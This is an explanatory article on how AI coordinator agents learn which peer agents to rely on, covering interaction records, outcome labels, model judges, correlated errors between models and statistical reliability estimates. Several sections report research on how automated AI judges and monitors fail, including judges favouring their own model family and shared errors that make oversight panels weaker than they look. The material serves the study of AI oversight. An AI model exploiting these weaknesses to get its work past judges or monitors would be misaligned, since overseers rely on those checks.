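# How AI agents learn which other agents to trust from past interactions, and how that trust goes wrong

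## What a peer profile is and why agents need one

A peer profile is one AI agent's assessment, based on a record of past work, of how reliable another agent is at different kinds of task. Agents need profiles when several of them share a job and none can check everything the others produce. Computer scientists have designed similar reliability ratings for online traders and file-sharing programs since the early 2000s. Agents that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are harder to assess because their wrong answers read much like their right ones.

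A coordinator is an agent or program that decides which peer gets a task or whose answer counts. A peer is any other agent whose work the coordinator may use. Suppose a coordinator has three peers. A is best at writing code, B at retrieval (finding a fact in a collection of documents), and C at mathematics. The coordinator can usually test A's programs and can redo some of C's calculations. Then someone asks what late fee a contract sets, and the contract is in an archive that the peers can search but the coordinator can't. A and C answer 2%, while B answers 1.5%. All three replies are short, plausible and free of hedging.

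*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) argues that a coordinator cannot verify everything, because sometimes the evidence is out of reach and sometimes judging an answer is as hard as producing it. In the paper's experiment, a central model had to choose among peers' answers in mathematics, retrieval and code, and the experimenters withheld the supporting documents from it on the retrieval tasks.

### Agents, records and profiles

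A language-model agent is a model plus the software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with the tools available, and the model uses the result to plan again. A multi-agent system has two or more such agents and at least one channel, such as a message or a shared file, through which one can affect what another does or knows. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were connecting agents on purpose. The exceptions were coding tools in which one agent hands sub-tasks to workers, and customer-service systems in which a router passes each query to a specialist. Many popular frameworks settle such hand-offs in advance through roles that a developer assigns (Qiao, 2026, *CADMAS-CTX*),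 whereas a profile lets the system learn which agent should get each task.

A peer profile is built from the *interaction record*, a stored log of which peer did what, on which task, and how it turned out. The *outcome label* is the verdict on each piece of work (right, wrong or a grade). Most agents already have some memory, and Feng and colleagues note that it preserves the content of past exchanges. But a coordinator could store every conversation it had with B and still have no tally of how often B was right about contracts.

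With invented figures, the coordinator's profiles of its three peers might look like this, each cell giving correct answers out of tasks attempted:

| Peer | Coding | Retrieval | Mathematics | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 39 of 60 |
| B | 8 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 60 |
| C | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 40 of 60 |

*Reliability* is the probability that a peer's work on a given kind of task is correct. Nobody can observe it directly, and the fractions in the table are only evidence of it. It differs from capability because solving a very hard problem once shows that a peer can do it, but not how often it will. *Expertise* is the pattern of a peer's reliability across kinds of task, shown for each peer in a row of the table. A coordinator that had only the single score per peer in the last column would rank B last and send the contract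 question to C, whose retrieval record is no better than a coin toss.

Dividing tasks more finely describes a peer better, but each category then collects observations more slowly. Qiao observes that a coding agent may do well on short, self-contained edits and fail at long debugging jobs, so a single "coding" record averages two different levels of ability. CADMAS-CTX therefore splits each skill by difficulty, by whether the task depends on earlier steps, and by whether it needs tools, which gives twelve cells per skill. Each cell holds the peer's own stated confidence, running tallies of successes and failures, and the number of observations.

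*Reliance* means acting on a peer's work without checking it. The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on people and machines. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Their example of too much trust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Their example of too little trust is paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Reliance can be observed in software agents, so there is no need to decide whether they have attitudes.

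*Calibrated trust* here means reliance that matches the peer's actual reliability and the costs of error and of checking. Suppose B really is 85% reliable on retrieval, and a clerk who always reads the contract correctly charges $20 to look it up. If a wrong fee would cost the company $1,000, an unchecked answer carries an expected loss of $150, and the coordinator should pay the clerk. If the error would cost $50, the expected loss is $7.50 and checking wastes money, even though B is just as reliable. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, use a similar criterion, defining calibrated reliance as the choice among delegating, checking and helping that minimises expected cost over the rest of the interaction. By this criterion, checking even a poor peer is pointless when the result could not change the decision.

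### Why the answer alone is not enough

When a test suite or proof checker is available, a coordinator should use it to judge each answer directly instead of relying on peer profiles. Without such a check or a profile, it has to judge an answer by how confident it sounds and how many peers agree with it.

A peer's stated confidence is a bad guide to whether to believe it. In one test in Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models read values off images of charts and stated their confidence out of 100. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro got 84.3% right with an average stated confidence of 97.8, while Anthropic's Fable 5 got 97.1% right with an average of 89.3. A coordinator that went by stated confidence would have preferred the less accurate model. In a harder test, six models searched a folder of financial documents in which the relevant ones were buried among irrelevant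 ones. On questions designed to need five linked look-ups, their accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez reports that stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. These results call for some caution because an audit found that several of the study's conclusions were sensitive to the automatic grader.

Asking a peer to assess its own work helps little. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared how confident models were in answers presented as their own and in answers presented as a user's. When the answers were presented as their own, the models' confidence scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. They gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when these were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's.

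Agreement is often more reliable, but that depends on the agreeing parties making different mistakes. It is least reliable when one model agrees with itself. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs that asked a model each question fifty times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

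Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The correlation was stronger among more accurate models, so better peers will not necessarily fix the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can hurt a team. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote had no information about which model to believe.

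Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models each wrongly accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the second model errs only where the first also does, both accept 5%, even though neither model is less accurate. After correcting for a bias towards answering yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that, across fifteen open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false.

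Pairing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. On one kind of readout of the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. On a second kind, shared acceptance rose slightly. Mixing families is still worthwhile, but it is a poor substitute for knowing how often each peer is wrong.

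For the late-fee question, suppose that the retrieval fractions in the table are true probabilities and that the peers err independently. The chance that A and C are both right and B is wrong is 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.15, or about 3.4%. The chance that B is right and A and C are both wrong is 0.85 × 0.55 × 0.50, or about 23.4%, multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers match. B's answer is the better bet if wrong answers match more than about one time in seven. The 87% from the Colombian test does not carry over, because an open question allows more ways of being wrong than a multiple-choice exam. Still, the match rate could easily exceed one in seven here, since A and C may both have opened the same superseded draft of the contract.

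### Where beliefs about a peer come from

A coordinator can learn about a peer from the peer's claims about itself, from past dealings with the peer, and from other parties' reports. These sources differ in how soon they are available and in what can corrupt them.

A peer's claims about itself, including the confidence it attaches to an answer and any list of skills it advertises, come first and take no effort to make. Given the evidence above, they deserve little weight, but they may be the only information available about a newcomer. CADMAS-CTX uses a peer's self-declared confidence as a weak starting value, which a modest number of observed outcomes outweighs.

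Direct interactions are the best evidence because they involve the coordinator's own kind of task and no one else has filtered them. But they accumulate slowly, and each one needs an outcome label.

An agent can use reports from others to fill gaps in its own experience. According to *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005), a second-hand observation is as good as the agent's own only if the peer behaves the same way towards everyone and the reporter tells the truth. The agent can't safely assume either condition. A *reputation*, meaning a score built from several parties' reports, has the same flaws as the reports behind it.

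Some evidence fits more than one of these categories. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) lets a peer present references from earlier partners. These are other parties' reports, but the peer chooses which to show, and a rational peer shows only the favorable ones. *FIRE* also has rules for what to expect of a peer before any dealings with it, for instance that an agent with the same owner will perform as agreed. Today, an agent can form similar expectations from knowing which model a peer runs on.

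Some evidence supports keeping the sources apart. In simulations, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more from their dealings than agents using an earlier system that treated all ratings alike. The simulation's design made that result more likely, since service got worse with distance and a far-off agent's rating was therefore a weaker guide to the service a customer would receive. All the simulated agents were also honest. But language-model peers plausibly serve some users better than others, if only because users phrase their requests differently and Reid and colleagues report that small changes in wording can alter a model's performance.

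### One profile or many

In the running example, the coordinator keeps all the profiles. Σ-Mem works this way, with one store that receives an outcome label for every peer on every task. Because all the labels are in one place, the store can also track which peers tend to fail together, information that a simple majority vote lacks.

Alternatively, each agent can keep its own profiles of its peers. Qiao chose this for CADMAS-CTX to avoid a single point of failure, and accepts that the profiles will diverge: an agent that often coordinates learns a lot about its peers, while one that seldom does has little evidence to use. If A has sent C forty mathematics problems and B has sent it two, A and B may hold different views of C, each reasonable given its own record. Pooling the records would help B, but one bad label or dishonest report would then mislead every agent at once.

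### Origins in computational trust

This choice between central and separate storage is older than language models. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) contrasted eBay's central server with schemes in which everyone keeps their own scores and asks others for theirs. It was an early paper in computational trust, the study of how programs can decide which strangers to deal with, and it turned counts of good and bad outcomes into a rating in which old feedback could gradually lose weight. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) combined the download experiences of a whole file-sharing network into one global trust value per member, so that users could avoid those who spread fake files. FIRE and TRAVOS (the latter by Teacy and colleagues) followed in the mid-2000s, for open systems of agents with different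 owners and possible reasons to lie. Both defined trust as a subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action, which is close to an estimate of reliability as defined above. These systems worked with numbers and assumed that someone could tell whether an interaction had gone well, for example whether a file was genuine or a contract had been kept.

These older methods are harder to apply to language-model agents. A free-text answer can be half right, or right for bad reasons, so someone has to grade it before successes and failures can be counted. FIRE's simulated world offered a single type of service, whereas one language model will attempt almost anything, with uneven skills that Reid and colleagues call "jagged". The model behind a name can also change. Ding could not recover which versions of GPT-4.1 had produced the answers in his main data, so he repeated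 part of the work with a logged version and found that the pattern held. Finally, the older systems calculated trust from tallies, which a peer's arguments could not change. A coordinator that is a language model reads the record as text, next to the peers' current arguments, and a persuasive wrong answer may influence it more than a long history of failure. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) studies that weakness in an extreme case, with five rounds of history and two peers, one always right and the other always wrong.

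## Recording interactions and judging who was right

Suppose the coordinator accepts B's answer of 1.5% and a clerk later confirms it from the contract. A log line reading "B, retrieval, right" is enough to raise B's tally from 17 of 20 to 18 of 21. But if B moves to a new model next month, or the clerk turns out to have read a superseded draft, that line won't show the coordinator which tallies to discount or correct.

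### What an entry should hold

A useful entry in the interaction record has six parts:

| Part | Example | What the coordinator can't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer and model version | B, on the March release of its model | Whether a change in B's results came from a new model, and which peers share a model |
| Task type and difficulty | Retrieval, one fact, several drafts in the archive | Whether a high score comes from skill or from easy tasks |
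| The work itself | "1.5%", the clause B quoted, and the instructions B received | The right label, if the first one was wrong |
| Outcome label | Right | B's reliability |
| Source of the label | A clerk who read the contract | How often the label itself is wrong |
| Cost of an error | $1,000 | Whether a $20 check is worth paying for next time |

A record of outcomes can easily omit how hard each task was. In the running example, A solved 18 of 20 coding tasks and C solved 11. If A's tasks were short edits and C's were long debugging jobs, C may be the better programmer, and recording more outcomes without difficulty would not reveal this. The record also has no outcomes for peers the coordinator didn't ask, which matters when it chooses whom to consult.

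The stored work should include what the peer received as well as what it produced. If B answers 2% because another agent gave it an old draft, the mistake isn't B's, but B's output alone doesn't show that. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automated methods could find the step that caused the failure in each of 220 failed runs of agent systems. One of the best methods found it in 30% of runs when given the full log, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% when information about the system's set-up was also missing.

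The entry should record who judged the interaction, because judges differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had eight models compare pairs of answers and then swapped their order. The weakest model changed 32% of its verdicts, and the strongest changed 12–15%. If one of these models graded A's work and another graded C's, the two agents' tallies are not comparable.

### Tests, reference answers and consequences

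When a program can test the work, its result is usually the best label available. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human grades on 120 completed computer tasks. Purpose-written checks agreed with the human grades on 113 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. The model judge often had access to only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest, while the checks read the application's state directly.

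But a test covers only what its writer thought to check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested three models on retail tasks. Judged only by the end result, GPT-5 had a success rate of 79%, Mistral 68% and Kimi-K2 61%. When a run also had to follow the proper procedure, the rates fell to 58%, 16% and 27%. A coordinator that recorded only end results would have ranked Mistral above Kimi-K2, which is the wrong order for any job where procedure matters.

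If someone has written down the correct answer, grading mostly means comparing two texts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) built 60 judges from different models, prompts and levels of reasoning effort, and gave each one 600 answers with verified solutions. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grading legal answers against official ones agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It still wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, sometimes because a correct answer lacked detail, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. Live work rarely comes with a reference answer, but a coordinator can mix in some tasks whose answers it already knows.

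Later consequences are a fourth source of evidence. If the company bills a 1.5% late fee and the customer pays without complaint, B was probably right. This evidence may take weeks to arrive. It is also biased, because a customer will dispute a fee that is too high but has no reason to mention one that is too low. A record built on complaints therefore makes a peer that underestimates fees look reliable.

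### How accurate model judges are

When there is no test or reference answer, a model usually does the grading, because it can grade almost any kind of work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on students' faulty programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

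Those models all date from 2025 or earlier, and judges are not lenient on every kind of task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose models judged whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. When they declared a success they were right 77–89% of the time, but they recognised only 35–65% of the real successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracies of 88–99% for the best judge on each of six sets of phone tasks. Judges in that study missed real successes when they relied too heavily on the last screenshot, or when a change, such as a deleted database entry, was not visible. A judge's error rates on one kind of task therefore do not reliably predict its error rates on another.

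A judge can miss an agent's mistakes if it is given only the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because its input was identical. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs, which here leaves zero. When the same judge was given every step and told to check each one, the difference was 1.00, meaning it flagged every faulty run and no clean ones.

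A good judge also doesn't help if its findings never reach the label. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their small company's ordering agent for a coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automatic pass/fail gate flagged none of those conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge had noted suspected bugs in 125. But its scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the gate ignored the form. Storing the judge's notes with each label would at least have let someone correct the labels later.

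### Whether judges favour similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers from 39 others. Across all nine judges, models whose answers resembled the judge's own got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

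One cause is that a judge without a reference answer tends to compare the work with what it would have answered itself. It then passes wrong answers that it would also have given and fails right answers that it would have missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated this by using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This bias is a problem for a coordinator, which most needs peers that can do what it can't.

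Favouritism is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right that they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In 9,312 verdicts across four open-weight families, judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, had put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. *CAREBench* (2026) found a similar, modest leniency in the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

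Hiding who wrote each answer does little to stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. A better precaution is to use a judge from a model family that none of the peers belongs to. The order in which answers appear can also change the verdict, and this needs separate treatment. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

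### What a noisy judge does to a profile

Let θ be a peer's true reliability, s the share of correct work that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and c the share of wrong work that it rejects (its specificity). The peer's expected pass rate is

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

If a judge passes 90% of correct work and rejects 60% of wrong work, a peer who is correct 90% of the time passes at a rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. A peer who is correct 60% of the time passes at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The judge's errors halve the gap between them, from 0.30 to 0.15. In general, the gap in pass rates equals the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1, where s is the share of correct work the judge passes and c is the share of wrong work it rejects. With the rates that Jain and colleagues found typical, 96% and 25%, the multiplier is 0.21 and the gap would be about six percentage points.

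If s and c are known, solving for θ undoes the damage:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Entering 0.85 gives back 0.9, and 0.70 gives back 0.6. Epidemiologists have used this Rogan–Gladen correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges, estimating s and c from a sample that people have also graded.

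The formula fails when s + c = 1, because the judge then passes right and wrong work at the same rate and its labels carry no information. The coffee company's gate had this problem because it passed everything. If s + c is below 1, the raw scores rank the peers in reverse.

Even a usable judge makes the estimate less certain, since dividing by 0.5 doubles any sampling error. A peer that passes 14 of 20 tasks has a corrected reliability of 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1. The coordinator would need about three and a half times as many tasks to match the precision of perfect labels. Uncertainty about s and c widens the interval further. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, narrowing the interval to less than 0.1 wide took about 200 human-graded answers, however many answers the judge had graded.

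The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every peer. Suppose the 0.6 peer shares the judge's base model, and the judge rejects only 40% of its wrong work as a result. The peer's pass rate is then 0.78, which the formula corrects to 0.76 instead of 0.6. The human-graded sample should therefore include enough work from each peer, or at least from each peer related to the judge, to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

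### Estimating reliability without known answers

Sometimes nobody has any labels, only several peers' answers to the same questions. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each peer's reliability and the right answers together. Suppose A, B and C have answered the same twenty yes/no questions about contracts:

| Answers | Questions | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final |
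|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| A differs from B and C | 2 | 64% | 28% |
| B differs from A and C | 4 | 90% | 95% |
| C differs from A and B | 4 | 90% | 95% |

A simplified version of the method, with a single reliability per peer and yes and no equally likely in advance, goes like this:

1. Treat the majority answer as correct and score each peer against it. A gets 18 of 20, or 0.9, and B and C get 16 of 20, or 0.8.
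2. Use these scores to work out how likely each majority is to be right. Where A differs, the chance that A is wrong and the others right is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. The chance of the opposite is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.064/0.100, or 64%.
3. Score the peers again, giving partial credit. A now gets 0.36 of a point, instead of none, for each question on which it stood alone.
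4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the fourth round, the method begins to favour A's answer over the majority's on the two questions where A disagreed with both B and C. Its final accuracy estimates are 0.95 for A and 0.72 each for B and C. It rates A higher because B and C each agree with A on 14 questions but with each other on only 12, as would be expected if A were accurate and the other two less so. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can also account for a peer that says yes too readily. Twenty questions are far too few in practice. *AGORA* (2026) proposes a different way to combine judges' grades and reports that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to match that method's accuracy.

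All of this assumes that the peers err independently, given the true answer. Suppose instead that B and C run on the same base model and always give the same answer. Let their true reliability be 0.7 and A's 0.9. On 100 questions, A will agree with them about 66 times, and B and C will never disagree. The method estimates reliability at 1.0 for B and C and 0.66 for A. It settles on these estimates in the first round, and more questions only reduce the reported uncertainty.

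Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't rule out agreement on a falsehood, since it can look exactly like agreement on the truth. They offer a partial check, which is to ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. In tests on three datasets, 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this check could certify 2–11%. It misses cases in which both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

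*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between judges directly instead of assuming independence. A simpler safeguard is to test peers on a few questions with known answers. A peer that is right 70% of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of answering twenty questions correctly in a row, so a test of that length would almost certainly reveal errors by B and C.

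### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had guessed at random. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. This matters because two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent.

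For a group of n judges, a convenient summary is the effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did so for choosing the better of two responses:

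| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models in the third row were each right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This doesn't seem to be only because some questions are hard for everyone. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors, the correlation between frontier models hardly changed on their main dataset. More independence doesn't guarantee better verdicts. A majority of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time,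 compared with 91.5% for the more independent mixed group of eleven.

When all nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Pairwise correlations can still understate how often all peers fail together, leaving no right answer to choose among theirs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed the same mathematics problem 5.2% of the time, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems.

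### Credit and blame for joint work

Often the only label is whether a team's result was right. Suppose B finds the fee clause and C calculates the amount due, and the invoice is right only if both do their step correctly. A correct invoice is then evidence in favor of both peers, but a wrong one shows only that at least one of them failed. If B is 85% reliable and C 95%, and they err independently, 19% of the invoices will be wrong. B will be at fault in 78% of those and C in 26%, including a few where both are.

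That calculation needs each agent's individual reliability, which team results alone may not reveal. A success rate of about 81% fits both 0.85 × 0.95 and 0.9 × 0.9, and if B and C always work together, more data won't show which pair of values is right. Individual reliabilities can be calculated if the agents change partners. If A and B succeed together 68% of the time, B and C 81%, and A and C 76%, then B's reliability is √(0.68 × 0.81 / 0.76), or about 0.85. This works only if each agent performs equally well with every partner.

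Another approach is to rerun the task without one peer and see what changes. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) defines an agent's credit as the team's score minus its score with that agent's contribution masked. But if two peers both found the right clause, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a peer adds over every order in which the team could have assembled, which gives each of the two half the credit. The number of possible sub-teams doubles with every added agent, so researchers usually approximate the Shapley value. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares both methods and recommends removing one agent at a time because it takes less compute and gives a less noisy signal.

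This kind of credit measures how much a peer changed the result, not how reliable the peer is. A checker that correctly confirms sound work gets no credit because it changes nothing. Knowing whose step went wrong is more useful for building a peer's profile.

Finding that step automatically is still difficult. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and no method found the exact step more than 14.2% of the time. With complete logs and the correct answer to the task, Chen and colleagues identified the agent 66% of the time and the step 30% of the time. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy on the step to 33%.

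The step that caused a failure is hardest to find in long runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that earlier methods found it in about 15% of logs around ten steps long and in almost none near a hundred. Their own method, which maps how each step depends on earlier ones, improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since reported better step accuracy than the methods it was compared with, but finding the step is still much harder than finding the agent responsible.

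Blaming the wrong agent for a failure distorts profiles much as a noisy judge does. Suppose B caused 80 of 100 failures and C caused 20, and the attribution method identifies the right agent 66% of the time. The record will then show about 60 failures for B and 40 for C, twice as many as C caused.

An agent's profile also depends on how blame is defined. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if B invents a clause and a checker whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, the checker is to blame. That makes sense for someone repairing the system, but B's profile would not show the error. A coordinator can avoid much of this problem by labelling work at each hand-off, so that B's clause is judged separately before C calculates anything from it.

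## Estimating reliability for each kind of task

Suppose, in a new example, that peer A got 9 of 10 tasks of one kind right and peer B got 80 of 100. A has the higher success rate, but with only ten tasks it may have been lucky. The coordinator needs to estimate each peer's reliability and how far off that estimate could be. It can do both with one short calculation, which Jøsang and Ismail used to rate online traders.

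### From counts to an estimate

Let θ be the peer's reliability. Before seeing any outcomes, the coordinator describes what it expects with a *prior*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where a value is more plausible. A convenient choice is the beta curve, whose height is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

The positive numbers α and β set the curve's shape. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, a flat curve that treats every reliability as equally plausible.

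Now suppose the peer gets k of n tasks right. If its chance of success is θ on every task, independently of the others, the probability of that run of outcomes is θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which only adds to the exponents:

θ^(α + k − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β + n − k − 1).

The result is another beta curve, so the coordinator can update its estimate by adding the successes to α and the failures to β. The textbook chapter Bayes Rules' *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model* has the full derivation. With the updated α and β, the mean and variance are

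μ = α / (α + β) and σ² = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1)).

The mean μ is the probability that the peer gets its next task right. The standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, is roughly how far the true reliability tends to be from μ.

With a uniform prior, A's nine successes and one failure give α = 10 and β = 2, so its mean is 10/12, or about 0.833, and its standard deviation is about 0.103. B has α = 81 and β = 21, so its mean is about 0.794 and its standard deviation is about 0.040. With 95% probability, A's reliability is between 0.59 and 0.98, and B's is between 0.71 and 0.87.

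Jøsang and Ismail let a partly satisfactory outcome add a fraction to both counts, so a half-right answer could add 0.5 to α and 0.5 to β. A language model can do the counting, but ordinary code should do the arithmetic. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, the model counts good and bad events in the public transcript and a program calculates the trust score.

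The more familiar error bar, the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for short records. It gives a peer with ten successes in ten tasks a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the beta estimate with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an older formula that also works well on small samples.

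Neither method accounts for similarity between tasks. Ten questions about one badly scanned contract are closer to one observation than to ten, because a peer that can't read the scan will get them all wrong. The methods also don't correct for a noisy judge, so the coordinator still has to convert pass rates into reliability.

### Penalising thin evidence

A cautious coordinator can rank peers by μ − γσ, where γ sets how heavily it penalises uncertainty:

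| Peer | Record | μ | σ | μ − 0.5σ | μ − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.833 | 0.103 | 0.782 | 0.730 |
| B | 80 of 100 | 0.794 | 0.040 | 0.774 | 0.754 |

Subtracting half a standard deviation keeps A ahead, while subtracting a whole one puts B ahead. The order changes at γ ≈ 0.62.

If the prior is right and only the next task matters, there is no reason to subtract anything from the mean, because it is already the probability of success. Under the uniform prior, there is a 68% chance that A is more reliable than B. But a uniform prior is rarely right. It treats a reliability of 10% as being as plausible as one of 75%, so a short lucky streak raises the estimate too much.

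Errors in reliability estimates matter more when there are many peers to choose from. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest favours estimates that happen to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which all the options are equally good. The highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average with three options, and by about two with thirty. Suppose a coordinator tries thirty newcomers, each 70% reliable, on ten tasks apiece. At least one of them will almost certainly get nine or more right, and a coordinator that started with a uniform prior will then estimate that newcomer's reliability at 0.83 or higher.

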